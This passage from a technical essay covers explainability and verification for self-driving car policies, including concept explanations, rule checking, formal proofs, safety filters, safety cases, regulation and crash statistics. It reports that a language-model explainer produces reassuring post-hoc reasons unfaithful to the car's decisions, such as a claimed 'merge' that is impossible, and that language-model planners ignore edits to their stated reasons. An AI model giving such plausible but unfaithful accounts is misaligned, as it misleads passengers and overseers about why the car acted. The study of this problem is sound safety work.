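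The classifier receives both the scene and the trajectory, so a braking trajectory might score highly for "approaching stopped vehicle" partly because people brake in that situation. The label would then reflect what the manoeuvre resembles as well as what the planner detected.

MIT News reports that the published system learned from 130 million labelled scenes. The system still misclassified some concepts in validation, according to The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars*.

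### What drivers learned from the concepts

Kenny and colleagues tested CW-Net on a closed course and a private lot with an experienced safety driver. A dashboard showed the detected objects, the planned trajectory and the concept values as percentages. The preprint describes three situations in which the driver misunderstood the car.

In one case, the car kept stopping just before a pickup and drop-off zone. The driver blamed the zone, but the display suggested that the cause was closeness to other vehicles. When the driver manually drove the car away from some parked cars, the value for closeness fell and the car set off. This test used a variant of the architecture, so the main design's faithfulness guarantee may not apply.

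In another case, the car braked beside a traffic cone, and the concept value for "approaching stopped vehicle" peaked shortly before the car stopped. When the team removed the cone, the car stopped in the same place with a similar peak, which rules out the cone as the cause. The evidence that the planner mistook the scene for one with a stopped vehicle still comes mainly from the concept values.

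The cyclist tests were the most worrying because the car's behaviour looked fine. It stopped every time, but the value for "close to cyclist" stayed below 1%. The driver gradually became more cautious and switched to self-driving at lower speeds. A later analysis showed that the perception system had detected the cyclist, but the planner had no suitable input for cyclists. A rule-based backup system overrode the planner and stopped the car.

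The driver was right to be cautious, but the low value alone didn't prove that the cyclist had no effect on the planner. The classifier was so unreliable that it could have mislabeled the cyclist, and the planner could have been responding to the cyclist under that other label.

The preprint reports no score for how well the driver predicted the car's behavior before and after seeing the explanations. It reports an online study in which 120 people went through the same three situations with either CW-Net's explanations or generic ones, then rated how much they agreed with the driver's mistaken first belief. Average agreement was 3.37 with CW-Net's explanations and 5.46 with generic ones, a very large difference of 1.58 standard deviations. But the CW-Net group had just been shown a different cause, so their lower ratings show that they accepted it without showing whether they could predict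 the car's behavior in a new situation.

The published version tests prediction more directly. The Rundown describes one online study with nine Motional experts and 30 non-experts, and another with 99 participants that compared concept explanations with information about speed and steering. CW-Net improved predictions, including during surprising events in the larger study. MIT News reports that safety drivers predicted the car's behavior more accurately. None of the three accounts gives the size of the improvement, and The Rundown notes that nobody has established whether the system reduces crashes.

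Tomov says the team also collected data on public roads around Las Vegas. According to The Rundown, a person drove the car in the 99-person study's public-road recordings, so the study doesn't show how well people anticipate a car driving itself in traffic.

### A language model that talks to passengers

Braoui and colleagues' June 2026 system uses a language model to explain a reinforcement-learning driver to its passengers. The model first turns a passenger's request into "drive faster", "drive more carefully" or "stop", and asks the passenger to confirm. While the car drives, the model checks whether the latest action conflicts with the request. If it does, the model writes one or two sentences to explain why.

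The model interpreted 32 of 33 test requests correctly. It mistook one request to stop for a request for careful driving, an error a passenger could correct at the confirmation step. Braoui and colleagues judged the explanations qualitatively and did not test them on passengers. They found them most useful when the car delayed or overrode a request for safety, and of little use when it made small changes in speed.

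The explanations are post-hoc, because the language model receives the request, the action and a summary of the surroundings, but nothing from inside the driving network. It is instructed to give the most safety-relevant reason nearby in a friendly and reassuring tone. If the network slowed down for no good reason 40 m before a crosswalk where somebody was crossing, the passenger would probably hear that the car slowed for the crosswalk.

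In one example from Braoui and colleagues, the model's explanation to a passenger is that the car is accelerating "to smoothly merge with traffic ahead". The simulated street has one lane in each direction and the network can't steer, so the car can't merge. The explanation sounds sensible enough that a passenger might not question it.

### Wrong explanations and overtrust

Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024), in *What Did My Car Say?*, studied what happens when people do notice such errors. They showed 232 people videos of a simulated self-driving car, with explanations spoken aloud and shown as text on the dashboard. Each person saw nine situations in three versions with identical driving. The explanation was correct in one version, gave the wrong reason in another, and gave both the wrong action and the wrong reason in the third. For example, when the car braked for a pedestrian, the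 wrong reason given was a cyclist.

| Average response | Correct explanation | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort relying on the car (0–10) | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Would rely on the car instead of taking control | 36.5% | 24.3% | 16.0% |
| Satisfaction with the explanation (0–10) | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Confidence in the car's driving ability (0–10) | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |

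Kaufman and colleagues were surprised that participants' confidence in the driving fell even though the driving was the same. When the car named the wrong action, confidence fell further if that action would have caused an accident. The participants were mostly young, averaging 23.6 years old, and were watching videos, but the differences are large and consistent across situations.

The loss of confidence may be reasonable. If a faithful explanation calls a pedestrian a cyclist, something is wrong with the car's perception, and its next mistake could matter more. The safety driver in the CW-Net tests reasoned similarly about a car that had stopped safely. But if a separate language model writes the explanation, the mistake may have nothing to do with how the car drives. Passengers can't judge how much a mistaken explanation should lower their confidence unless they know how the car produces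 its explanations.

People can also trust a system too much. Kaufman and colleagues cite work by Cabitza and colleagues in which non-experts tended to miss errors in explanations and believe the system anyway. They also cite studies with conflicting findings on whether explanations reduce or increase over-reliance.

How easily people notice an error in an explanation probably matters a lot. The instructions for a driving experiment in *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (2025) include the example "You should turn left because the radio is set to NPR", which hardly anyone would believe. The errors in Kaufman and colleagues' study were subtler, but participants could still compare them with the video. A plausible but unfaithful reason is harder to notice because it matches everything a passenger can see. It could therefore increase the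 passenger's trust without good reason.

Trust may also change little when people see a car fail. Tambwekar and Gombolay's participants watched the same policy either reach the finish line or crash before making their predictions. Those who saw the crash had a less favourable attitude to the system, but their trust ratings were not significantly different. Tambwekar and Gombolay suggest that a simulation on a screen may not feel serious enough to affect trust, so the result may not hold in a real car.

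More information can help, but it also takes attention. Kaufman and colleagues cite an experiment by Koo and colleagues in which drivers were safest when the car explained both how and why it was acting, although they preferred to hear only why. In earlier work on an AI driving coach, Kaufman and colleagues found that too much information overwhelmed people. The Rundown reports, citing the project's own page, that drivers also needed time to interpret the percentages on CW-Net's display, and that a commercial display would have to avoid distracting them.

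### What different people need to know

A passenger in a robotaxi usually can't take over the driving. She mainly needs a short reason when the car does something unexpected or doesn't do what she asked, and Braoui and colleagues are right to keep their system silent the rest of the time. Since she has few ways to check the reason, a reassuring tone is risky unless the reason is faithful to how the car made its decision.

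A safety driver must decide within seconds whether to intervene, so an explanation is useful only if it comes before the mistake. At 50 km/h, a car travels 14 m during a one-second glance at a display. The cyclist tests suggest that the absence of a concept can be the most important information in an explanation, but it is easy to overlook. A warning that the planner isn't responding to a detected cyclist would be easier to use than a list of percentages.

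Engineers have more time than passengers and need explanations they can test. The concept values gave the team reason to doubt that the cone was causing the stops, which they could easily check by moving it. Engineers also need details that would only confuse a passenger. Braoui and colleagues trained their network to stop at red lights by placing an invisible vehicle of zero length at the stop line. "The light is red" is enough explanation for a passenger, but an engineer who didn't know about the invisible vehicle could look for a fault in the wrong part of the system.

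None of these experiments involved crash investigators, but their needs follow from their task of reconstructing a single event. They need a complete reasoning path, the raw sensor recordings, and a record of which component controlled the car at each moment. In the cyclist tests, the concept values alone would not have shown that a backup system had applied the brakes. Investigators would also need to know what the display showed the safety driver, because a misleading explanation could have delayed her intervention.

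## Checking a readable policy before it drives

Explanations help drivers and passengers while a car is moving. If a policy is readable, engineers can also check its rules for faults before the car drives.

### Reviewing the rules

Suppose a car's policy for the right turn consists of four rules:

- *proceed*: IF the signal is green and nobody is near the car's path, THEN keep turning.
- *yield*: IF a person is on the crosswalk, THEN brake.
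- *stop-at-red*: IF the signal is red and the car is before the stop line, THEN brake.
- *resume*: IF the goal is to yield and the crosswalk is empty, THEN make turning the goal.

The signal is green or red, the car is before or past the stop line, and the crosswalk is empty or has a person near or far from the car's path, which makes twelve situations. The table shows which rules match in each. Green has one row because the stop line makes no difference when the signal is green.

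| | Crosswalk empty | Person far from the car's path | Person near the car's path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | *proceed* | *proceed*, *yield* | *yield* |
| Red, before the stop line | *stop-at-red* | *yield*, *stop-at-red* | *yield*, *stop-at-red* |
| Red, past the stop line | no rule | *yield* | *yield* |

When the signal is green and a person is far from the car's path, *proceed* and *yield* both match but call for different actions. This may be deliberate, since drivers differ and the policy can use learned utilities to choose between the rules. But if only braking is acceptable, the reviewer should restrict *proceed* to an empty crosswalk. *Yield* and *stop-at-red* can also match at the same time, which is harmless because both rules make the car brake.

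The gap appears if the light turns red while the car is waiting past the stop line for someone to cross. Once that person has crossed, no rule matches, and the car may sit in the intersection until the light turns green again. The *Resume* rule can never fire, because it requires yielding to be the goal and no rule sets that goal.

Thirty yes-or-no conditions would give over a billion combinations, too many for a table. A program called a solver can search them without listing them all. Let Cᵢ be the IF side of rule i, and let W hold facts about the world, such as that a person near the car's path is on the crosswalk. The solver looks for a situation that makes one of these true:

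$$\text{conflict: } W \wedge C_i \wedge C_j \;\text{ (with different actions)} \qquad \text{gap: } W \wedge \neg C_1 \wedge \dots \wedge \neg C_n$$

If there is no such situation, the rules have no conflict or no gap.

*A Decidable Confluence Test for Cognitive Models in ACT-R* (2017) presents a related test for confluence, which means that a model ends in the same state whichever matching rule fires first. A driving model meant to reproduce different human choices would fail this test, so a failure is a reason to examine the model but isn't necessarily a fault. *An Operational Semantics for the Cognitive Architecture ACT-R* (2017) explains that such analysis is difficult because ACT-R lacked a formal definition of its production system and its many implementations differ in technical details. The paper supplies an abstract definition and a translation into a programming language that already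 has analysis tools.

Gaps between rules can be very small when the conditions involve numbers. In *Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams*, Bhattacharyya, Davis and colleagues (2021) used Soar to build a copilot for an air taxi. Its rules covered throttle values below 0.9 and above 0.9 but not 0.9 itself, so the throttle went past its maximum of 1.0. The copilot could also recommend switching to another position sensor without checking that the new one was reliable. Five of the nine faults they list were design errors in the copilot. They found them through a mixture of simulation and formal verification.

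A rule learned from a bad human habit can pass all of these checks. Suppose several drivers say in interviews that they speed up when the light turns amber, and no other rule mentions amber. A rule learned from these interviews conflicts with no other rule and fills a gap. If the drivers do speed up at amber, NL2CA's training will also give the rule a high utility. A person reading the rule may notice the problem, but a program needs a separate statement of what the car is allowed to do to detect it.

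*Towards a Digital Highway Code* (2022) proposes writing traffic rules as machine-readable timed automata, which are diagrams of states and transitions with clocks. Running several in parallel could show where the rules conflict with each other. For example, a car waiting past the stop line can't both give way to a pedestrian and keep the intersection clear.

### Writing a requirement in temporal logic

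Linear temporal logic, which NL2CA uses as a step in writing rules, can also state what a policy must never do. One requirement for the right turn is that whenever a pedestrian is in the crossing, the car does not enter it. Let p mean that a person is on the crosswalk and c that the car is on it:

$$G\big((p \wedge \neg c) \rightarrow \bigcirc \neg c\big)$$

At every moment, if a person is on the crosswalk and the car isn't, the car must still be off it at the next moment. The requirement applies only when the car is off the crosswalk because otherwise a car already halfway across when somebody stepped out would violate it by failing to clear the crosswalk by the next moment.

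A parked car meets this requirement, so the developer also needs one that requires the car to make progress. *Ensuring Safety at Intelligent Intersections* (2024) gives plain-language examples of both, such as "always stay in lane" and "eventually turn left". For the right turn, "eventually complete the turn" would be too strong if people never stopped crossing. A fairer version requires the car to complete the turn if the crosswalk eventually stays empty and the signal stays green.

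### Testing every branch of a tree

Suppose a small decision tree controls the car's speed in the right turn. If somebody is on the crosswalk and the crosswalk is less than 8 m away, the car brakes at 3 m/s². Otherwise it keeps its speed. The tree makes five decisions a second. The checker has to cover every approach that starts 8 to 20 m from the crosswalk at up to 30 km/h, with a person on the crosswalk throughout.

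1. On the branch for an empty crosswalk, p is false, so the car can't violate the requirement.
2. On the branch for 8 m or more, the car travels at most 1.7 m before the next decision, so it is still at least 6.3 m away.
3. On the branch for less than 8 m, the car brakes, but stopping from 30 km/h takes 11.6 m. It therefore enters the crosswalk.

The checker returns a counterexample, such as a car 7 m away at 30 km/h. The mistake was keeping the same speed earlier. Checking only the decision at 7 m would miss this, because braking is the right decision there.

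If the developer caps the approach speed at 20 km/h, the car starts braking at least 6.9 m from the crosswalk and needs 5.1 m to stop, so the proof succeeds. The proof still doesn't cover a person who steps out when the car is 4 m away. Harder braking would help, but no policy can stop a moving car in time if somebody steps out half a metre in front of it. The developer can slow the car further near crosswalks or limit the requirement to cases where stopping is physically possible.

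König, Marton and colleagues (2026), in *VESPA*, automate this kind of reasoning for whole sets of states. If Sᵢ is the set of states that the system could be in after i decisions, the next set is

$$S_{i+1} = \bigcup_j f(S_i \cap R_j,\; a_j)$$

Rⱼ is the region of states that lead to leaf j, aⱼ is the action at that leaf, and f is the world's response. Each question in the tree tests one feature, so every region is a box, and Sᵢ is easy to cut into pieces that each have one action. The program encloses the result of each piece in a new box. Because these boxes can be slightly too large, the check can raise a false alarm, but a pass is still a proof.

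Bastani and colleagues, whose VIPER algorithm trains decision trees to imitate neural networks, also verified several of the resulting policies. In some cases, they wrote the tree and the laws of motion as linear inequalities and used a solver to search for a violation of the property being checked.

| Task | Tree | Property | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari *Pong* | 769 nodes | How far the input can change without changing the action | Under 2.9 s for each of five states |
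| Simplified *Pong* | 31 nodes | The paddle never misses the ball | Under 5 s |
| Cart-pole | 3 nodes | A pole on a moving cart stays up for ten steps | 1.5 s |
| Cart-pole, another policy | 3 nodes, with formulas in the leaves | The pole returns to upright after small disturbances | 3.9 s |

The tree for simplified *Pong* had played perfectly in tests, but the solver found a counterexample in which the paddle could miss a ball near the edge of the screen. Bastani and colleagues used it to find the region where the tree chose a bad action, then added one node to fix it. The proof then succeeded. The tree's readability made the proof fast and the repair easy, which is one of the better arguments for readable policies.

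The ten-step proof is much weaker. In the standard cart-pole simulator, a step lasts 0.02 seconds, so ten steps cover only 0.2 seconds. König and colleagues chose six tree-based policies with nearly perfect scores and tried to verify them for 200 steps. All six passed for ten steps, but none passed for 200, and one passed for only 27. In one case, they sampled 100 million starting positions and found 12 that led to a failure. A test of 1,000 random runs would have about a one in 8,300 chance of finding such a failure.

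VESPA also uses the counterexamples for training. It traces each failure back to earlier states and starts half of the new training runs there. On cart-pole, this raised the average number of verified steps from 63.8 to at least 92.7. The same procedure without counterexamples reached 85.2. Most runs ended because the verifier ran out of memory, and the average score fell from 496 to 423 out of 500. On a task where a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, 53 of 60 runs ended with a policy proven to reach the top within 200 steps.

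None of these proofs concerns a car in traffic. Cart-pole has four state variables, whereas the Interstate 94 tree in an earlier section had 19 inputs, and following sets of states takes more computation as the number of variables grows. Paleja and colleagues argue that their driving trees can be verified in time proportional to the number of nodes multiplied by the number of features. This is plausible for single decisions. For example, the leaf formula *acceleration = 0.5 × distance − 5* is linear, so checking distances of 0 and 5 m is enough to show that all distances in that range give accelerations from −5 to −2.5 m/s². But they give no measured running time, and their argument doesn't cover what happens over many decisions.

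One example requirement is that the car never accelerates at more than 5 m/s² when a human is within 5 m. A car could meet this requirement while accelerating hard towards someone, so proving that a policy meets it would provide little assurance of safety.

### Verifying neural networks

In a common type of neural network, each unit is either on or off for a given input. The network is a simple formula for any one pattern of on and off units, but 40 units allow about a trillion patterns. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) note in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* that checking even a single decision over a range of inputs is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in the worst case.

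| Method | Example | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact solving | Marabou | A proof or a concrete counterexample | Time can grow exponentially with network size |
| Bound propagation | α,β-CROWN | Limits on the output over a range of inputs | Loose limits may settle nothing until the program splits the range |
| Probabilistic bounds | PT-LiRPA | A limit on the probability of an unsafe action | Some unsafe inputs may remain |
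| Enumeration | RF-ProVe | A map of where the policy acts unsafely | Fast versions are approximate |

In Marzari and colleagues' comparison, bound propagation consistently outperformed exact solvers as the number of checks grew. On an aircraft collision-avoidance task, the exact method took 6,352 seconds to map the unsafe region, while the approximate method RF-ProVe found 90.5% of it in 0.3 seconds with an error of 0.06%.

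In an older comparison, Bastani and colleagues measured how long it took to check a decision tree and a neural network that played *Pong*. The tree took less than 2.9 seconds per state. With Reluplex, a predecessor of Marabou, the network took between 12 and 649 seconds for four states and timed out after an hour on the fifth. Given the results above, newer tools would probably narrow this gap. The network was also trained separately, so it wasn't the same policy in another format.

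*Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) makes a fairer comparison by converting small networks into trees that behave identically. This made verification up to 21 times faster for the hill-climbing car but at most twice as fast for cart-pole, so the advantage of trees depends on the task. An exact copy of a network may also have to test weighted sums of features, which would make the tree hard to read even if it is faster to verify.

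The networks in Marzari and colleagues' comparison are small, and the checks cover single decisions under sensor noise. The field has no standard benchmarks for checking behaviour over many steps, and verifying transformers, the type of network behind most language models, remains an open problem. These methods are far from being able to check a planner that writes its reasons in English.

### What a proof leaves out

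A proof covers only the model of the world that the developer supplies. If pedestrians in the model walk at no more than 2 m/s, the proof doesn't cover a child who runs faster than that. Verification without such a model can produce unrealistic counterexamples. When Bhattacharyya and colleagues verified their copilot without a model of the aircraft, they got counterexamples such as an altitude that stayed at zero at full throttle.

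Errors in translating a policy for the checker can be worse than a failed proof. Bhattacharyya and colleagues found that one wrongly declared variable allowed the checker to prove properties that should have failed. Including some requirements that the policy is known to violate can therefore help catch such errors. If the checker proves any of them, the translation is wrong.

The proof does not cover perception either. A developer can allow for a half-metre error in a pedestrian's distance by checking a wider range of inputs, but if the software misses the pedestrian completely, the proof only covers how the policy behaves at an empty crosswalk.

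Learned utilities cause a further problem, because NL2CA chooses a rule with utility 0 over one with utility 10 about once in 1,200 choices. If the rule with utility 0 drives the car at a pedestrian and the car faces this choice once per turn, it will probably make the unsafe choice at least once in 1,000 turns. A checker that covers every possible choice will correctly report a violation, however low the unsafe rule's utility is.

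The developer could make the finished policy always choose the rule with the highest utility. The checker would then need to consider only the rules chosen this way, but the proof would hold only while the utilities stayed fixed. Bhattacharyya and colleagues' translation doesn't handle numeric utilities. It gives each Soar rule priority or no priority, and they leave learning agents to future work.

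### Safety filters and the stated reasons

Defenders of learned utilities can reply that the policy doesn't have to be perfect if a fixed *safety filter*, also called a shield, blocks unsafe actions while the car drives. For the right turn, the filter could force the car to brake whenever a person is on the crosswalk and the remaining distance d is too short for one more decision at the current speed:

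$$d < v\,\Delta t + \frac{v^2}{2b}$$

Here v is the speed, Δt the time between decisions and b the braking rate. At 20 km/h, with the values from the tree example, the filter brakes once the crosswalk is less than about 6.3 m away, no matter how *proceed* was selected.

This is a good reply for hazards that someone can describe in advance. A one-line filter is far easier to verify than a policy with hundreds of rules. But as König and colleagues point out, using a shield moves the proof from the policy to the shield, which must be safe and must stay in place when the car drives. Marzari and colleagues add that demonstrations of such shields have mostly involved small, discrete problems. The filter above also depends on the same perception as the policy.

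More general filters use the same logic as verification. *Towards Safe Autonomous Intersection Management* (2024) starts from requirements in temporal logic and works backwards to find all the positions and times from which vehicles can still meet those requirements. A filter can then reject any action that would take a vehicle out of this set. If the law changes, the developer changes the requirement and recalculates the set.

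When a filter overrides the policy, an honest and complete reasoning path has to include the filter's step. Suppose *proceed* fires because the person is far from the car's path, but the filter makes the car brake. A log of the rules alone would give a reason for driving on, even though the car stopped. The log also needs the filter's reason, for example that the crosswalk was 6 m away and the car needed 6.3 m to stop. If the filter only checks whether the car is inside a calculated set, the log can record that the car was about to leave that set, but this would tell a passenger little.

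The filter could instead remove *proceed* before the policy chooses among the matching rules. Then *yield* fires and the log looks normal, which is more misleading because the car might have gone ahead without the filter. The log should list the blocked rule and why the filter blocked it. If *proceed* was the only rule that matched, removing it leaves no rule to fire, so the car needs a default action. Soar's preferences can keep all of this in one trace, since a rule that rejects *proceed* appears there with its conditions.

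Filters can also distort learning. Suppose the *proceed* rule fires, the filter brakes, and the human driver in the recording braked too. If the training program compares the car's final action with the human's, *proceed* gets the full reward for an action it didn't propose. Its utility rises, and the car becomes more dependent on the filter. To avoid this, the program has to base the reward on the action the rule proposed.

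### Using reasoning paths to direct simulation

Proofs leave so much out that developers still need simulation, and reasoning paths can help them choose what to simulate. The simplest measure is rule coverage, the share of rules that have fired at least once. In the four-rule example, three drives are enough to fire every rule that can fire: one with a green signal and an empty crosswalk, one with a person near the car's path, and one with a red signal ahead. None of these drives includes the conflict or the gap.

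A better measure is how many combinations of matching rules have been tested. The table at the start of this section contains six, including the case where no rule matches, so a developer can see that the three drives leave three untested. For a decision tree, the equivalent is to test every path from root to leaf, and most of Paleja and colleagues' driving trees have 16 such paths. Testing a path once doesn't prove that it is safe. The braking branch in the example above works at 20 km/h but fails at 30, so tests should include the extremes of each branch.

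Random tests are a poor way to reach rare paths. A tester would need about 3,500 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing a rule that fires once in 1,200 choices. Because the log records the random draw, a developer can set the draw so that the rare rule fires and watch what happens next. For rare scenes, developers can instead get starting positions from VESPA's method of tracing failures backwards, and Marzari and colleagues suggest using maps of unsafe regions to decide where to collect more data.

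When the environment's rules are too complicated for a verifier, another learning agent can search for situations that the policy handles badly. To test adaptive cruise control, *Interpretable Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, 2026) builds a simulated highway where an adversarial agent learns to drive irrationally. In this approach, the adversary usually controls another road user and earns a reward when the car under test gets into difficulty.

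Reasoning paths could make the adversary's reward more informative. The adversary could earn −log q for triggering a path that appeared in a share q of earlier runs, which is 0.7 for a path seen in half of them and 6.9 for one seen in a thousandth. It would then be rewarded for triggering unusual decisions even before any of them led to a crash. The developer would have to limit what the adversary can do, for example by capping how fast a pedestrian can move. Otherwise, the easiest way to trigger a rare path may be to make someone appear half a metre in front of the car.

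## Reasoning paths as evidence in a safety case

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For the right turn, the main claim could be that the car turns right at signalized intersections, in daylight and at up to 20 km/h, without unreasonable risk to pedestrians. The argument would divide this into narrower claims: the car detects people on the crosswalk, decides to yield to them, and brakes in time. Each claim needs its own evidence, such as tests on labelled images for detection and measured stopping distances for braking. Reasoning paths are mainly evidence about the decision to yield.

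### What standards and regulations ask for

The ISO standards for road vehicles divide hazards by cause. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, such as a broken brake sensor. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken but the design isn't good enough for the situation, such as a network that responds to the walk signal instead of the pedestrian. Under ISO 21448, developers should also look for hazardous scenarios that nobody has listed yet, and reasoning paths could help here. For example, if an engineer sees in the logs that a car yields only when the walk signal is on, they have found a hazardous scenario in which a pedestrian crosses without the signal.

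ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, requires an assurance argument for AI components that covers both the training data and the finished network. It treats explainability as one of several properties that can support the argument. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case in which a reader can trace every claim to its evidence. It also requires measurements in service that show whether the claims still hold. It doesn't prescribe a type of algorithm, so an opaque network can meet it. All of these standards are voluntary unless a regulator or customer demands them. MISRA's *Safety assurance argument context for automated driving* (2024) comes from a working group that has already published model safety arguments for ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 and is trying to establish what highly automated vehicles need.

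More recently, in June 2026, the UN forum for vehicle regulations voted for identical rules on automated driving systems under two international agreements. According to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, countries in the 1958 agreement recognize each other's approvals, so manufacturers can sell a car approved in one country in the others without further checks. The United States, Canada and China belong only to the 1998 agreement, which has no mutual recognition.

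UN Regulation No. 185, the version under the 1958 agreement, was not yet in force in late 2026. UN News (2026) reported in June that it would enter into force in about a month, but the formal notification from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will be adopted and take effect on the same day, at the end of January 2027 at the earliest. Each country still has to bring the version under the 1998 agreement, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, into national law, according to *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) by NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator.

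The safety case is central to both versions. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft, notes that the rules emphasize it over a single performance threshold. According to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative told the forum that the rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on pass-or-fail tests. This lets developers submit reasoning paths as evidence but doesn't require them to.

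Explanation is still an open question for regulators. In October 2026, Japan proposed examining whether end-to-end systems need requirements of their own. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary, Japan's paper raises concerns that it is hard to see how these systems make decisions, reproduce their behaviour or find the root cause of an accident. Under the draft mandate for the next phase of work, proposed amendments are due by January 2029 and must be technology-neutral. A requirement to produce reasoning paths therefore seems unlikely soon, though a requirement to be able to explain accidents seems more plausible.

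The UN rules require cars to record data. Recommendations summarized by GlobalAutoRegs include time-stamped events, such as switching the system on or off, and detailed vehicle and sensor data around a collision. An April 2026 proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) would make camera images mandatory from 7 seconds before a triggering event to 7 seconds after it. A car at 20 km/h covers 39 m in 7 seconds, so the images would show most of its approach to a crosswalk. They would help investigators check whether the car perceived the scene correctly, but would not show why it chose its action.

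The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) is already in force for fully automated vehicles. It requires a safety management system, an assessment of the manufacturer's safety concept against relevant traffic scenarios, and reports of data from cars in use. The United States has voluntary guidance, which NHTSA is updating and which may include a chapter on the safety case.

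### From a reasoning path to a safe car

Suppose a developer submits thousands of reasoning paths in support of the claim that the car is acceptably safe. The argument from the paths to that claim needs four premises:

1. The recorded path produced the action.
2. A reviewer can tell a sound path from an unsound one.
3. The paths seen in testing represent those the car will follow in service.
4. Sound paths lead to safe outcomes.

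A reasoning path is sound if its rules suit the situation as the car perceived it and its conclusions follow from those rules. The argument works only if all four premises are true. Even if each premise is 90% likely to be true, the probability that all four are true could be as low as 60%.

The system's design determines whether the recorded path produced the action. A production system's log records the steps that produced the decision itself, provided that its symbols are reliable. Most of the language-model planners tested so far, however, changed their plans little when researchers edited their stated reasons. A developer who submits such text as evidence should also report how editing it affects the planner's output, and repeat the test for each new version of the software.

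It is less clear whether reviewers can recognize unsound paths. The experiments on explanations tested whether people could predict a car's behaviour or accept the right cause, not whether trained reviewers could pick out a bad rule. Developers could test this with little effort by planting known bad rules in a policy and counting how many the reviewers find.

Reviewers can't read every reasoning path, because a car that makes five decisions a second produces 18,000 of them an hour. If a reviewer reads 300 paths chosen at random and finds nothing wrong, she can be 95% confident that no more than 1% of all paths are unsound. That still allows up to 180 unsound paths an hour. Reviewing the rules is more efficient, and so is having software select unusual paths for a person to read.

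Readable policies have an advantage when it comes to showing that testing represents service, because a developer can count how many different paths the tests produced. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard result in statistics, uses these counts to predict how often something new will turn up:

$$P(\text{new path}) \approx \frac{N_1}{N}$$

N is the number of observations and N₁ is the number of paths that appeared exactly once. Suppose testers record one path for each of 10,000 right turns, and 20 of the paths appear only once. The chance that the next turn follows a new path is then about 0.2%, or one turn in 500. A fleet that makes 50,000 right turns a day would at first follow unreviewed paths about 100 times a day.

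This estimate assumes that the streets in service resemble those in testing, so it could be badly wrong in a new city. The car can also follow a familiar reasoning path in an unfamiliar scene. In the decision-tree example, it took the same braking branch at 20 and 30 km/h but stopped in time only at 20 km/h.

The claim that sound paths lead to safe outcomes is the weakest of the four. In NL2CA's highway scene, the hand-written model had a reasoning success rate of 98.67% but completed only 25% of its drives successfully. This doesn't refute the claim outright, because the reasoning measure probably also counts unsound decisions as successes. But in a safety case, the 98.67% would look like strong evidence of safety despite the failed drives.

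A fully sound reasoning path can still lead to an accident. A car might proceed because a pedestrian is far from its trajectory, just before she starts to run. The rule it followed could be right in nearly every such situation and still be too risky. That depends on how often pedestrians run and how much room the car leaves, which can't be learned from the reasoning path. Formal proofs can connect rules to outcomes, but only within a model of how pedestrians and cars move.

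### Counting crashes instead

A critic could argue that reasoning paths don't belong in a safety case because what matters to a pedestrian is whether the car hits her. Regulators approve drugs based on trials even when nobody knows how the drugs work, and examiners license human drivers after watching them drive. Readable reasons could also make a reviewer more confident than the car's record justifies. On this view, developers should test the car in as many scenarios as they can and count crashes per mile.

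How many miles this takes depends on the severity of the crash. Suppose fatal crashes occur independently at a constant rate of λ per mile. The probability of having none in m miles is e^(−λm). To be 95% confident that the true rate is below λ, a developer needs enough miles to make this probability 5% or less:

$$e^{-\lambda m} \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad m \ge \frac{\ln 20}{\lambda} \approx \frac{3}{\lambda}$$

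About 1.26 people died per 100 million vehicle miles in the United States in 2023, according to NHTSA. With this figure as λ, the developer needs about 238 million miles without a death. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in the RAND report *Driving to Safety*, used an earlier rate of 1.09 and calculated 275 million.

A car with half the human fatality rate would have only a 22% chance of passing this test by driving 238 million miles without a death. After one death, the requirement rises to about 376 million miles.

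These distances are now achievable. CTV News reports that private robotaxi fleets in China and the United States grew to 8,000 vehicles in 2025. If each vehicle drove 150 miles a day, they would cover 238 million miles in about 200 days. But the vehicles belong to different companies and run different software, so their miles can't be pooled as evidence about any one system.

The best data come from Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet. Kusano and colleagues (2025), who work for Waymo, compared its crash rates over 56.7 million driverless miles with estimated rates for human drivers in the same areas. Crashes with serious or fatal injuries were 85% less frequent (95% interval 39% to 99%), and crashes that injured pedestrians were 92% less frequent. Waymo's figures to September 2025, which cover 127 million miles, show about 90% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries.

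A 90% reduction in serious crashes could hardly be due to errors in the human benchmark, although researchers have to estimate how many minor crashes people don't report. It is far better evidence of safety than exists for any policy based on a cognitive model, none of which has carried passengers in traffic. But 127 million miles is too few to show that the death rate is below the US average. Even with no deaths, the upper bound on the rate would be 2.4 per 100 million miles, nearly twice that average.

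### What the miles leave out

Large mileage totals can provide very little evidence about a particular situation. If a situation comes up once in every million miles, a fleet meets it about 127 times in 127 million miles. Even with no failures, the failure rate could be as high as 2.3% per encounter. If it comes up once in every ten million miles, the fleet meets it about 13 times, and the failure rate could be as high as about 21%. Developers can stage rare situations thousands of times in simulation, but only if a person or program has identified them.

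Software updates create a similar problem. The 8,000 vehicles in the example would drive 36 million miles in 30 days. If they all received new software each month and miles driven on earlier versions didn't count, a month without a death would give an upper bound on the fatality rate of 8.3 per 100 million miles, more than six times the US average.

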